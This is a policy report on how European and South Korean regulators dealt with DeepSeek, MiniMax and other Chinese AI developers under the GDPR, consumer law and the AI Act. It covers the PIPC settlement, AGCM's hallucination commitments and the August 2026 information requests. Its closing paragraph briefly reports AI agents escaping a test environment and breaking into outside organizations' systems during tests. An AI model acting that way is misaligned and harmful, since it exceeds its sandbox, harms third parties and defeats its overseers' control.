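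Every European data protection authority can pursue DeepSeek because the company has no office in the EU. Under the GDPR, a company whose main European office is in one country deals chiefly with that country's authority. A representative does not count as an office, so hiring Prighter in Vienna as its representative did not put the Austrian authority in charge, and DeepSeek still has to deal with each authority separately. Marco Scialdone of Euroconsumers, a consumer group that had asked the Garante to act, wrongly attributed this to the lack of an EU representative when he spoke to Andrews.

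The European Data Protection Board tried to coordinate the national authorities by widening its ChatGPT task force in February 2025 to cover AI enforcement. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Board would also set up a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters (Foo, 2025, *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*). Christakis and Raj note that the Board did not mention DeepSeek by name, but the task force was meant for AI companies with no office in the EU, and some of the authorities that replied to Andrews expected it to lead to joint action against DeepSeek. The task force could help authorities agree on questions and share the replies, but only the national authorities could demand answers. The results in the table all came from authorities in a single country.

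### How South Korea got further

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), dealt with the same company in the same months and obtained much more. DeepSeek had entered the Korean market on January 15, 2025, with a privacy policy available only in Chinese and English. In it, the company said it would collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms" but did not explain why. DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea either, so the PIPC emailed its questions.

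DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean legal requirements into account when it launched its service worldwide. Christakis and Raj date the admission to January 31, but they also give that date for the PIPC's inquiry, so one of the dates is probably off by a few days. DeepSeek's correspondence with European authorities contains no similar admission.

On February 15, at the PIPC's recommendation, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores. Existing users could keep using it, and DeepSeek had agreed to the withdrawal, though Andrews described it as a ban. By late February the company had a local representative. On March 17 it let users keep their prompts out of its training data. On March 28 it submitted a Korean-language privacy policy and told the PIPC that it had never collected keystrokes and had drafted the passage about them before deciding what to collect.

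The PIPC's inspectors had also found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this for cloud services, security and improving the interface. The PIPC saw no need to send the full text of prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers on April 10. It also added an age check and fixed security weaknesses, including some in the access controls around its development systems.

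The PIPC published its findings on April 24 and told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already transferred. On April 28, DeepSeek reported that it had complied and put the app back in Korean stores, about ten weeks after removing it. DeepSeek had 60 days to file a compliance report, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

Some of what the PIPC learned was technical. It established that DeepSeek trained its models on public material, including web pages, and on users' prompts. It learned where prompts went and where DeepSeek's systems were weak. The repeat inspections also give the PIPC a reason to talk to the company after the dispute ends, which no European authority had arranged by January 2026. But the PIPC was enforcing a privacy law, and its published findings do not cover what dangerous users could do with the models.

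European users did not get the same treatment. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj still found no clear way for them to opt out of training on their prompts, only a general right to object.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated with one and not the other

Christakis and Raj give three reasons for the difference, based on the regulators' powers and DeepSeek's conduct rather than on any statement by the company about its motives.

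They first point to the PIPC's record. In a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Such an order is a serious threat to a company whose main product is a model, though a weaker one here because anyone could already download R1's weights. Europe's powers were also not obviously weaker than the PIPC's. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the Garante had fined OpenAI weeks before.

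Christakis and Raj also note that South Korea requires a foreign company with a business unit in the country to make that unit its representative, while the GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm. A local subsidiary is easier to put pressure on than a hired firm. But South Korea strengthened this rule only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had withdrawn its app, appointed a Korean representative and added the opt-out, so the change can explain little of that cooperation.

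They think the third reason, the market, may matter most. DeepSeek may have valued the South Korean market more than that of any single European country. This fits its reply to the Garante, in which it said it did not want the Italian market that the ban then took away. In South Korea, DeepSeek wanted its app back, and the PIPC had set out what it needed to do.

Christakis and Raj set a simpler point in DeepSeek's favor against all three. The company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and within about two weeks authorities across Europe and in South Korea were contacting it or discussing it. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing when the Garante banned ChatGPT in 2023, and it restored service within weeks. A small research company with few lawyers might well answer one regulator properly and the rest badly or not at all.

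DeepSeek's size explains the delays better than it explains the denial. DeepSeek sent the denial after one day, although the Garante had allowed 20 and a company short of legal staff would have had good reason to use the rest. Size also doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek went four months without an EU representative, since firms like Prighter do that work for clients.

The cost and clarity of each demand probably mattered at least as much as the regulator's power. South Korea had one regulator with a list of things to fix, and the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to make a single appointment, which it did within a week. On May 6, 2025, Berlin asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, in the same month that it obeyed the Greek order. Berlin's demand was also clear, but it was far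 more expensive to meet because DeepSeek ran its service from China.

### Contacts with the AI Office before August 2026

For general-purpose models, the AI Act replaces the many national authorities with a single regulator, the AI Office. The AI Office could not impose fines during the first year that the Act's duties for these models applied.

Andreas Mätzler, the founder of Prighter, represents providers before the AI Office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the Office's approach as "very cooperative" until its powers took effect. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests, which Mätzler reads as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready and a representative in place. He has a commercial interest in both, but he also has direct knowledge of how the Office treats providers. His account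 probably covers contacts with at least one Chinese developer, since MiniMax is a client of his firm.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), which dates the requests to August 29, reports that more than 30 of the companies that received them had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office asked these companies about copyright and training data, and asked a separate group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety and security. Arab48's figure of more than 30 companies for the safety requests seems to combine the two groups. The informal talks were therefore useful mainly with developers already willing to talk, and the AI Office had to start with formal letters for the rest.

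### Which Chinese developers have a representative under the AI Act

The Commission's form for training-data summaries has a box for the provider's representative, so the published summaries show which providers have appointed one. MiniMax has appointed one, according to its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Z.ai's summary, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology's *The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026), has "N/A" in the box. DeepSeek (2026) lists no representative in its technical documentation for V4, which it released in April 2026.

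| Developer and model | Company listed as provider | Representative under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, M3 | Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. | Prighter GmbH |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 family | Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. | "N/A" |
| DeepSeek, V4 | DeepSeek AI | None listed in its technical documentation |

Z.ai's "N/A" is a proper answer if the GLM-5 models qualify as open source and carry no systemic risk. DeepSeek, which released V4 under the MIT license, would be exempt on the same conditions. An official can use the Commission's formula to work out how close V4 comes to losing the exemption. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. Its pre-training would have passed 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens, a little over twice what DeepSeek used for V3. If DeepSeek used more than about 34 trillion tokens, it would need a representative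 for V4, and Prighter's existing mandate under the GDPR would not be enough.

It is less clear where Alibaba and Moonshot stand. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index kept by the Dublin research lab AIAL, lists 80 training summaries but none from either company. The index also omits the GLM-5 summary, so a company's absence from it is weak evidence that the company has published nothing. Alibaba's position matters more because it needs a representative for its closed Qwen 4 model unless one of its EU companies acts as the provider, as OpenAI's Irish company does.

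Chinese developers have been moving toward compliance with the European rules. On August 7, 2026, days after enforcement began, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider whose summary the Dublin researchers could find (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Their index has since added DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. MiniMax, but not Z.ai, has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

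Prighter, in Vienna, could be a useful contact for European officials because it represents both DeepSeek under the GDPR and MiniMax under the AI Act. The leading Chinese lab changes every few months, but officials could keep the same contact. A question about M3 would still have to go from Brussels to Vienna, then to a company in Singapore ("Pte. Ltd." is the Singaporean form of a private company), before it reached MiniMax's engineers in Shanghai.

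## A worked case: what DeepSeek told the Italian competition authority

The fullest published account of a Chinese frontier developer describing its models to a European regulator comes from a case about chatbot warnings. Between April and December 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, examined whether DeepSeek had made it clear to Italians that its chatbot sometimes invents facts. AGCM (2025) summarized DeepSeek's answers in the decision that closed the case, and published it with DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form setting out the company's commitments.

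### The complaint and a slow start

DeepSeek's chat window carried a single notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no warning about hallucinations, the term AI developers use for invented or false answers. DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that answers might contain errors, but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find them.

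*Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes at length the charges brought by the competition authority, AGCM. AGCM argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is a commercial decision, and that consumers cannot make it properly if they think its answers are fully reliable. They might then rely on a false answer in a decision about their health or money.

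AGCM sent DeepSeek its charges and a list of questions on April 2, 2025, got no response, and published the notice in its weekly bulletin on June 16 instead. On August 27, DeepSeek asked to see the case file. It submitted a draft offer in mid-September, and AGCM held a hearing with the company on September 16. On September 22, DeepSeek filed a written defense, a revised offer and its answers to the April questions. It revised the offer again on November 21.

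Three people from the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher signed the offer. AGCM did not name the people who spoke for DeepSeek at the hearing, so it is unclear whether an Italian official ever talked to an engineer.

### The four commitments

AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. In return, it made four commitments binding:

1. A permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, telling them always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. A similar notice goes on the sign-up page.
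2. A further notice inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
3. A full Italian translation of the terms of use, which visitors with an Italian internet address see by default. AGCM called this the first national version of the site anywhere, although DeepSeek had already written a Korean privacy policy for South Korea's regulator.
4. Work on the models themselves to reduce hallucinations.

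The fourth commitment is the interesting one for AI safety, because it concerns how DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek described three stages:

- During pre-training, it filters out low-quality data, on the reasoning that a model trained on unreliable text will give unreliable answers.
- During post-training, it trains the model further on pairs of questions and answers written to reduce hallucinations. It also uses a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and has tuned it to penalize invented ones.
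- Once the model is in use, it can search the web for current information, and the search system favors authoritative sources.

DeepSeek named four kinds of hallucination it would work on (search, rewriting, legal and behavioral) but did not define them. It also promised to hold workshops for its staff on Italian consumer law, and then to write question-and-answer pairs meant to keep the model from breaching Italy's Consumer Code. If DeepSeek did this, an Italian consumer law shaped a small part of a Chinese frontier model's training data.

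DeepSeek's four commitments have no end date. It had 90 days to carry them all out and 120 days from receiving the decision to report back. AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million for failing to comply, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it fails repeatedly. AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek gave it incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information, which gives the company some reason to be truthful.

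It would be very hard to show that DeepSeek had broken the fourth commitment, because the published text gives no current hallucination rate, target, test or model version. AGCM could have checked a commitment that, for example, named one model, tested it on 1,000 legal questions in Italian with web search off, and required fewer wrong answers after 90 days. DeepSeek also seems to have finished much of the work already. It wrote that it "has built" the question-and-answer pairs and "has optimized" the reward model, while AGCM's decision presents the same steps as future work.

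AGCM had little reason to push for more. It considered the notices and the translation enough to settle its complaint and welcomed the technical work as an extra, describing it as an experiment in self-correction by AI models. It had to decide whether DeepSeek had informed consumers properly, and it did not need error rates for that.

### How much of this was new

DeepSeek had also covered many of the same points in a public document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. In *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, Chow connects the document's publication with Beijing's growing oversight of the industry. The table compares what AGCM recorded with what DeepSeek has published.

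| Subject | What DeepSeek told AGCM | What DeepSeek has published |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Several datasets available online | Public online information and data licensed from others |
| Filtering | Removes low-quality data | Removes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement |
| Question-and-answer pairs | Wrote some specifically to reduce hallucinations | Its researchers produce them, and a small share may draw on users' input |
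| Reward model | Penalizes hallucinations | A prompt used with a reward model, in the supplement to the R1 paper |
| Live sources | Web search that favors authoritative sources | Retrieval from outside sources to reduce hallucinations |
| Presence in Italy | Website open to Italians since November 2, 2023; no offices outside China | Not covered |

AGCM learned a few things that DeepSeek's general disclosure leaves out, such as the purpose of the reward model and the preference for authoritative sources. But these are common techniques, and a specialist would have guessed most of them. DeepSeek's website gives more detail on filtering and data sources than AGCM's decision does.

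Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025). In the supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes, DeepSeek denied having intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI during one phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM still could not tell how much of the data DeepSeek had crawled itself and how much came from existing datasets, or exactly what data had turned V3 into R1. AGCM's published record does not answer either question.

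AGCM may know more than it published. Its decision repeatedly cites DeepSeek's written answers of September 22, but only the commitments form is public. The answers might contain more technical detail, but they are unlikely to contain much about dangerous capabilities because the questions were about warnings to consumers.

The most useful new fact may be legal. DeepSeek told the Garante in January 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market, but eight months later it told AGCM that Italians had been able to use its website since 2023.

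### Why DeepSeek engaged with AGCM

DeepSeek negotiated with AGCM while the Garante's ban still stood. The two authorities' demands were hard to reconcile, since a sign-up page in Italian makes little sense for a company barred from processing the data of people in Italy. AGCM did not mention the Garante's order in its decision.

DeepSeek said only that it had a keen interest in cooperating. It probably cooperated mainly because the commitments took little effort, as with the Greek order to appoint a representative. It had to add three notices and translate one document, and the technical work was largely under way. In exchange, it avoided a finding of infringement and a possible fine. Meeting the Garante's objection to data storage in China would have taken far more effort.

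The timing probably mattered too, since by September 2025 DeepSeek had dealt with the Greek and South Korean authorities and hired lawyers in Milan. It also seems not to have contested AGCM's authority, although it pointed out that it had never advertised in Italy. The French developer Mistral did contest it, arguing that Italian consumer law did not apply to its chatbot before May 29, 2025, when it began promoting the service in Italy (AGCM, 2026).

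DeepSeek may have cooperated in South Korea to regain that market, but this is a weaker explanation for its cooperation in Italy. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni* reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek's apps were still unavailable in Italy. Settling with AGCM could not have lifted the Garante's ban, as DeepSeek's lawyers must have known.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

AGCM had to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion because the conduct had taken place online. AGCOM, which is Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, refused, arguing that the case fell under that law and therefore belonged to AGCOM itself.

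AGCOM relied on recital 119 of the AI Act, under which a chatbot can serve as an online search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge into a single answer. DeepSeek's chatbot does this when a user turns on the "Search" button, so AGCOM concluded that DeepSeek was an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act.

AGCM gave four replies:

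- Search is optional, and the chatbot does not always use it even when the user turns it on. AGCM's staff asked DeepSeek "how are you?" in Italian and got a friendly reply. Google answered the same question with results about a song by the singer Dalida.
- AGCOM had the order of reasoning backwards. Under the Digital Services Act, a service must first be an intermediary, meaning that it transmits, caches or hosts other people's content, before it can count as a search engine. AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek did any of these.
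- The recital says only that AI systems *can* be intermediary services.
- The Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in place, and Italian law gives AGCM sole power over unfair commercial practices. The EU's Court of Justice has held that consumer rules give way only to sector rules that are incompatible with them.

The fourth reply was enough for AGCM to keep the case, even if AGCOM was right about search engines.

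On that question, the European Commission has since moved toward AGCOM's view. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to be designated as one (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) had urged this step in February, arguing that the law should look at what a service does, regardless of whether it returns links or writes an answer. ChatGPT would also give a friendly reply to "how are you?", so AGCM's test now looks like a poor guide to the law. However, the decision does not classify DeepSeek, and the strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

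The classification matters for a technical channel because the Digital Services Act can give regulators a basis for more probing questions. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) describes its questions to Google about AI search summaries, including how Google processes data, trains the system and ranks sources. Google replied that AGCOM had no legal basis for the questions but answered them anyway. AGCOM was not satisfied and referred the matter to the Commission on April 29, 2026. AGCOM had also reserved the right to act against DeepSeek using AGCM's evidence, but there is no public sign that it has.

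### Compliance and the other chatbots

DeepSeek's 90 days ran out in mid-March 2026, and its report was due no earlier than mid-April. The notices are easy to confirm. Punto Informatico found the Italian warning on the log-in page in January. In its April 30 press release, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), AGCM wrote that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added", but it did not mention a compliance check or give any figures on hallucinations. Neither AGCM nor DeepSeek appears to have published the compliance report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models improved because of the case.

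The same press release covers two similar cases, against Mistral and against NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. AGCM also closed both by accepting binding commitments, without finding an infringement. Mistral promised notices and translations, and had done everything except translate its whole website before AGCM decided. NOVA AI also agreed to tell users that it only passes on other chatbots' answers. DeepSeek was the only one of the three to offer technical work on its models.

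*Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cordone, 2026), written by an Italian lawyer, advises other AI companies that a permanent notice in the user's own language may satisfy AGCM, and that the authority also looks favorably on technical measures. Companies that follow this advice will have little reason to disclose more than DeepSeek did.

Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that AGCM opened another such case in November 2026, against Use AI, partly over its warnings about hallucinations. Use AI sells a single subscription to models including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. It can improve its warnings, but only the developers can change how they train the models.

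## Demanding technical information under the AI Act

AGCM, a consumer authority, asked DeepSeek whether it had warned users about false answers. The AI Office can ask developers how much compute they used, what data they trained on and which safety tests they ran. How much it can demand depends mostly on whether the model carries systemic risk. Article 53 of the AI Act sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the related records.

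### What the technical documentation contains

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the documentation's minimum contents.

| Item in Annex XI | What it would add for a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Almost nothing for an open-weight model, which anyone can inspect; a good deal for a closed one like Alibaba's Qwen 4 |
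| Training process, with the main design choices and the reasons for them | How the developer got its results, especially from reinforcement learning |
| Training, testing and validation data: type, source, amount, selection and cleaning | Whether the developer trained on another company's model, and whether it filtered out dangerous material |
| Compute and training time | Whether the model passed 10^25 operations |
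| Energy use | A check on the compute figure |

Officials can use the energy figure to check the declared compute. Nvidia's H800 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to about 2 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a developer declared V3's compute but ten times that much energy, an official would have good reason to ask what the extra energy was used for. Since the same company supplies both numbers, this check is more likely to catch mistakes than deliberate misreporting.

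Annex XI requires tests for dangerous capabilities only if the model carries systemic risk. For other models, an official with the complete file would know how the developer built the model, but not necessarily whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

Chinese developers already publish some of this information. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, including some synthetic data. But Stanford CRFM scored both Alibaba and DeepSeek zero on explaining how they acquire their data. The official documentation would add the most information about data.

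DeepSeek has published less about V4 than it did about V3. Its eight-page technical documentation for V4 covers the architecture, size and license, and describes the data in general terms, but omits the number of training tokens, the compute, the energy use and any safety results. The headings closely follow the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, except that DeepSeek left out the sections on the training process, compute and energy. Those sections are for regulators, so DeepSeek broke no rule by omitting them from a public document. But outsiders cannot work out V4's compute without the token count.

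The AI Office could ask a developer for information that shows whether it qualifies for the open-source exemption, because the exemption does not protect it from such questions. If DeepSeek answered that it had trained V4-Pro on 40 trillion tokens, well above the roughly 34 trillion that would reach the systemic-risk threshold, it would have to give the AI Office its full technical documentation and do the safety work Article 55 requires.

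### The public training summary

Even open-weight developers must publish a summary of their models' training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the Commission's template for this summary, a six-page form with sections on the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data. The form is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to enforce their rights. The paper reports finding only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer.

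MiniMax's summary for M3 is a good example of how much information the form obtains from a Chinese company. MiniMax selected the largest size range for each type of data it used, which means more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as its only large public dataset. It also ran its own web crawler from about April to December 2025, and it listed the kinds of sites the crawler visited but no domain names.

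The top size range for text data is too broad to help determine whether a model crosses the compute threshold. It would include both DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a V4 trained on 34 trillion.

The section on synthetic data bears on the American accusations of distillation. In it, a provider must state whether it trained its model on the outputs of other AI models and, if so, which models. MiniMax named only its own models, including M2.7. If the AI Office doubted this, it could ask for supporting records, such as logs of which model produced which data.

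A company could still distill a competitor's model without naming it in that section. If someone else had already collected the competitor's outputs into a free public dataset, the company would report the dataset with its other public data, where it has to name only datasets that make up more than 3% of its public data of that type. The form also does not count the use of AI to clean or label data as synthetic data.

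MiniMax's form reports no audio in the training data but ticks audio as a type of synthetic data used for training. It also says M3 reached the EU market on June 1, 2026, but the form, marked version 1.0, is dated July 22. Providers are supposed to complete it before the model reaches the market. These are small matters, but a regulator would have to clear them up before relying on the rest of the form.

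MiniMax explains in its *Terms & Policy* that it publishes documents to support customers who plan to deploy its models in the EU. Pressure from European customers may therefore lead Chinese developers to release some documents without a regulator asking.

### How the Chinese summaries compare

Researchers at AIAL in Dublin, two of whom wrote the study with Gahntz, grade the published summaries on transparency (how clear and complete a summary is) and usefulness (whether anyone could act on it). They had graded 64 summaries by early December 2026.

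| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | C+ | C |
| Tencent Hy3 | C+ | C |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 | D+ | D+ |

Only Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lower than DeepSeek on transparency. But MiniMax and Tencent scored the same as Google and slightly higher than OpenAI and Anthropic. The highest scores went to small, mostly European projects, such as the models of the French company Pleias.

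American summaries share many of MiniMax's faults. In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most providers using Common Crawl did not say which version. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which is very close to MiniMax's wording.

The bigger difference is in which developers publish summaries at all, since Alibaba and Moonshot are absent from AIAL's index. The index's list of 46 models with missing summaries includes no Chinese models, but it is probably incomplete, because in August the researchers named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had released models without a summary they could find.

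### What Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
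- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

Annex XI then also requires the technical documentation to include the evaluation methods and results, and to describe any adversarial testing and how the developer adapted the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

A safety official would want these records more than anything in Article 53. UK and US government testers could measure how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated network attack, but they tested only the finished model. Moonshot may know when that ability appeared during training, whether the model can help with biological weapons, and which risks it considered before releasing the weights.

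The security and serious-incident duties fit open-weight developers poorly. Anyone can download the weights Moonshot has posted, so the security duty matters mainly for its unreleased models. A developer can spot serious incidents on its own service but will rarely hear about those involving private copies of its model.

### How a request under Article 91 works

The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the procedure for requesting information. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its EU representative must supply the information. A lawyer can reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for errors.

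The Commission can ask for the documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It cannot ask for information only because safety researchers would find it interesting. For an open-weight model without systemic risk, it can therefore ask mostly about copyright, the training summary and whether the exemption applies. For a model with systemic risk, almost any question about dangerous capabilities is relevant to compliance.

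Outsiders can influence what the Commission asks developers. The Act's scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48, can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. This gives independent specialists a way to put a technical question to a Chinese developer. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a request, according to Mondaq. Siemens, for example, could complain if Alibaba didn't give it the information it needed about Qwen. The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, Mätzler reports. An engineer at a Chinese lab could in principle use it, though probably at considerable personal risk.

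Article 91 lets the Commission demand written answers, but not question the engineers who know the model best. According to Mondaq, the Act does let the AI Office interview people when it inspects an AI system that a developer has built on its own model. DeepSeek's chatbot appears to qualify, but the power would be hard to use on staff in Hangzhou.

### Simple requests and formal decisions

EU law often distinguishes between a simple request for information, which a company may decline, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer or risk a fine. Mondaq describes this distinction in the AI Act's rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under those rules, a company that chooses to answer a simple request can still be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply.

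Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Yet the AI Office titled its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies have a legal duty to answer the Commission's requests for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and only then does the company risk a fine for silence. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this two-step practice from other areas of EU law. A Chinese developer that received one of the first requests therefore had a duty to answer it, but probably would not have faced an immediate penalty for ignoring it.

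### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers three weeks after receiving them. Mätzler dates the requests to Monday, August 24. Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right because Euractiv reported the requests on August 26. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week. According to Boursorama (2026), Virkkunen also wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

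Accounts of the number of companies also differ. Euractiv and Mondaq count more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, but the Commission's own statements point to a total of slightly over 30 for both subjects together:

- On August 26, a spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training.
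- On September 1, the Commission again gave a total of more than 30 and named two main subjects, safety and copyright.
- Virkkunen later gave the breakdown in an interview that appears in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. About 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data.

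Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety requests covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after releasing it. The Commission also sent guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation.

These questions suit companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights and run their own services. A Chinese open-weight developer could give truthful but nearly useless answers to the questions about theft and monitoring. It would be more useful to ask Moonshot which dangerous abilities it tested for before releasing Kimi K3, what results would have made it keep the weights private, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

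The AI Office has few people to follow up on the answers. Before the requests went out, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Writing separate questions for open-weight developers would take some staff time, but it would probably produce more information than sending every developer the same letter.

### Which Chinese companies were asked, and what they answered

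Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that the requests went to Chinese companies as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not name the Chinese companies or say which questions they got.

Some Chinese companies almost certainly received the copyright questions, which went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered the Commission informally. In early August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and others were therefore obvious targets, unless they had satisfied the Commission in some other way.

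It is less certain that any Chinese company received the safety questions. Arab48 reports that the Commission is reviewing the safety measures of Chinese companies, among others, but it describes all of the requests as being about safety, so this is weak evidence. Moonshot is the most likely recipient, since Kimi K3 probably puts it among the ten or so companies with the most advanced models. But the Commission may have chosen from companies whose models it already knew to carry systemic risk, and no Chinese developer has publicly said that it has notified the Commission of such a model.

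There is no public information on how the Chinese companies replied, and neither the Commission nor any Chinese developer has confirmed a particular reply. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing responses from more than 30 companies, which suggests that most recipients answered.

The copyright requests may have prompted the summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, which AIAL found only after early August. But the number of summaries from all countries rose from 39 to 80 by early December, and AIAL complains that summaries are very hard to find, so it may have overlooked some in August. Even if the requests worked, they produced a public form about data sources, which reveals little about safety.

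### What American developers have told Europe

American companies already had a regular way to give the AI Office safety information before the requests, largely through the Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, which appeared in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, evaluations and safeguards, normally before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

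In early September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not listed. MiniMax ticked "Yes" to being a signatory in its training summary, but it was not on the Commission's list seven weeks later. The Commission warns that new names can take time to appear, so MiniMax may have signed, but its own form is the only evidence that it did.

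Signing the Code has less to offer a Chinese open-weight developer. If its models carry no systemic risk, the safety chapter does not apply and the open-source exemption removes most of the transparency duties, leaving little but copyright. But a developer that does not sign misses regular contact with the AI Office, which chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

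The summer's security incidents gave the AI Office much more to ask American companies about. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. At the end of July, Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) traces the break-ins to a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which left the models with real internet access. There is no public record of whether Anthropic notified the AI Office.

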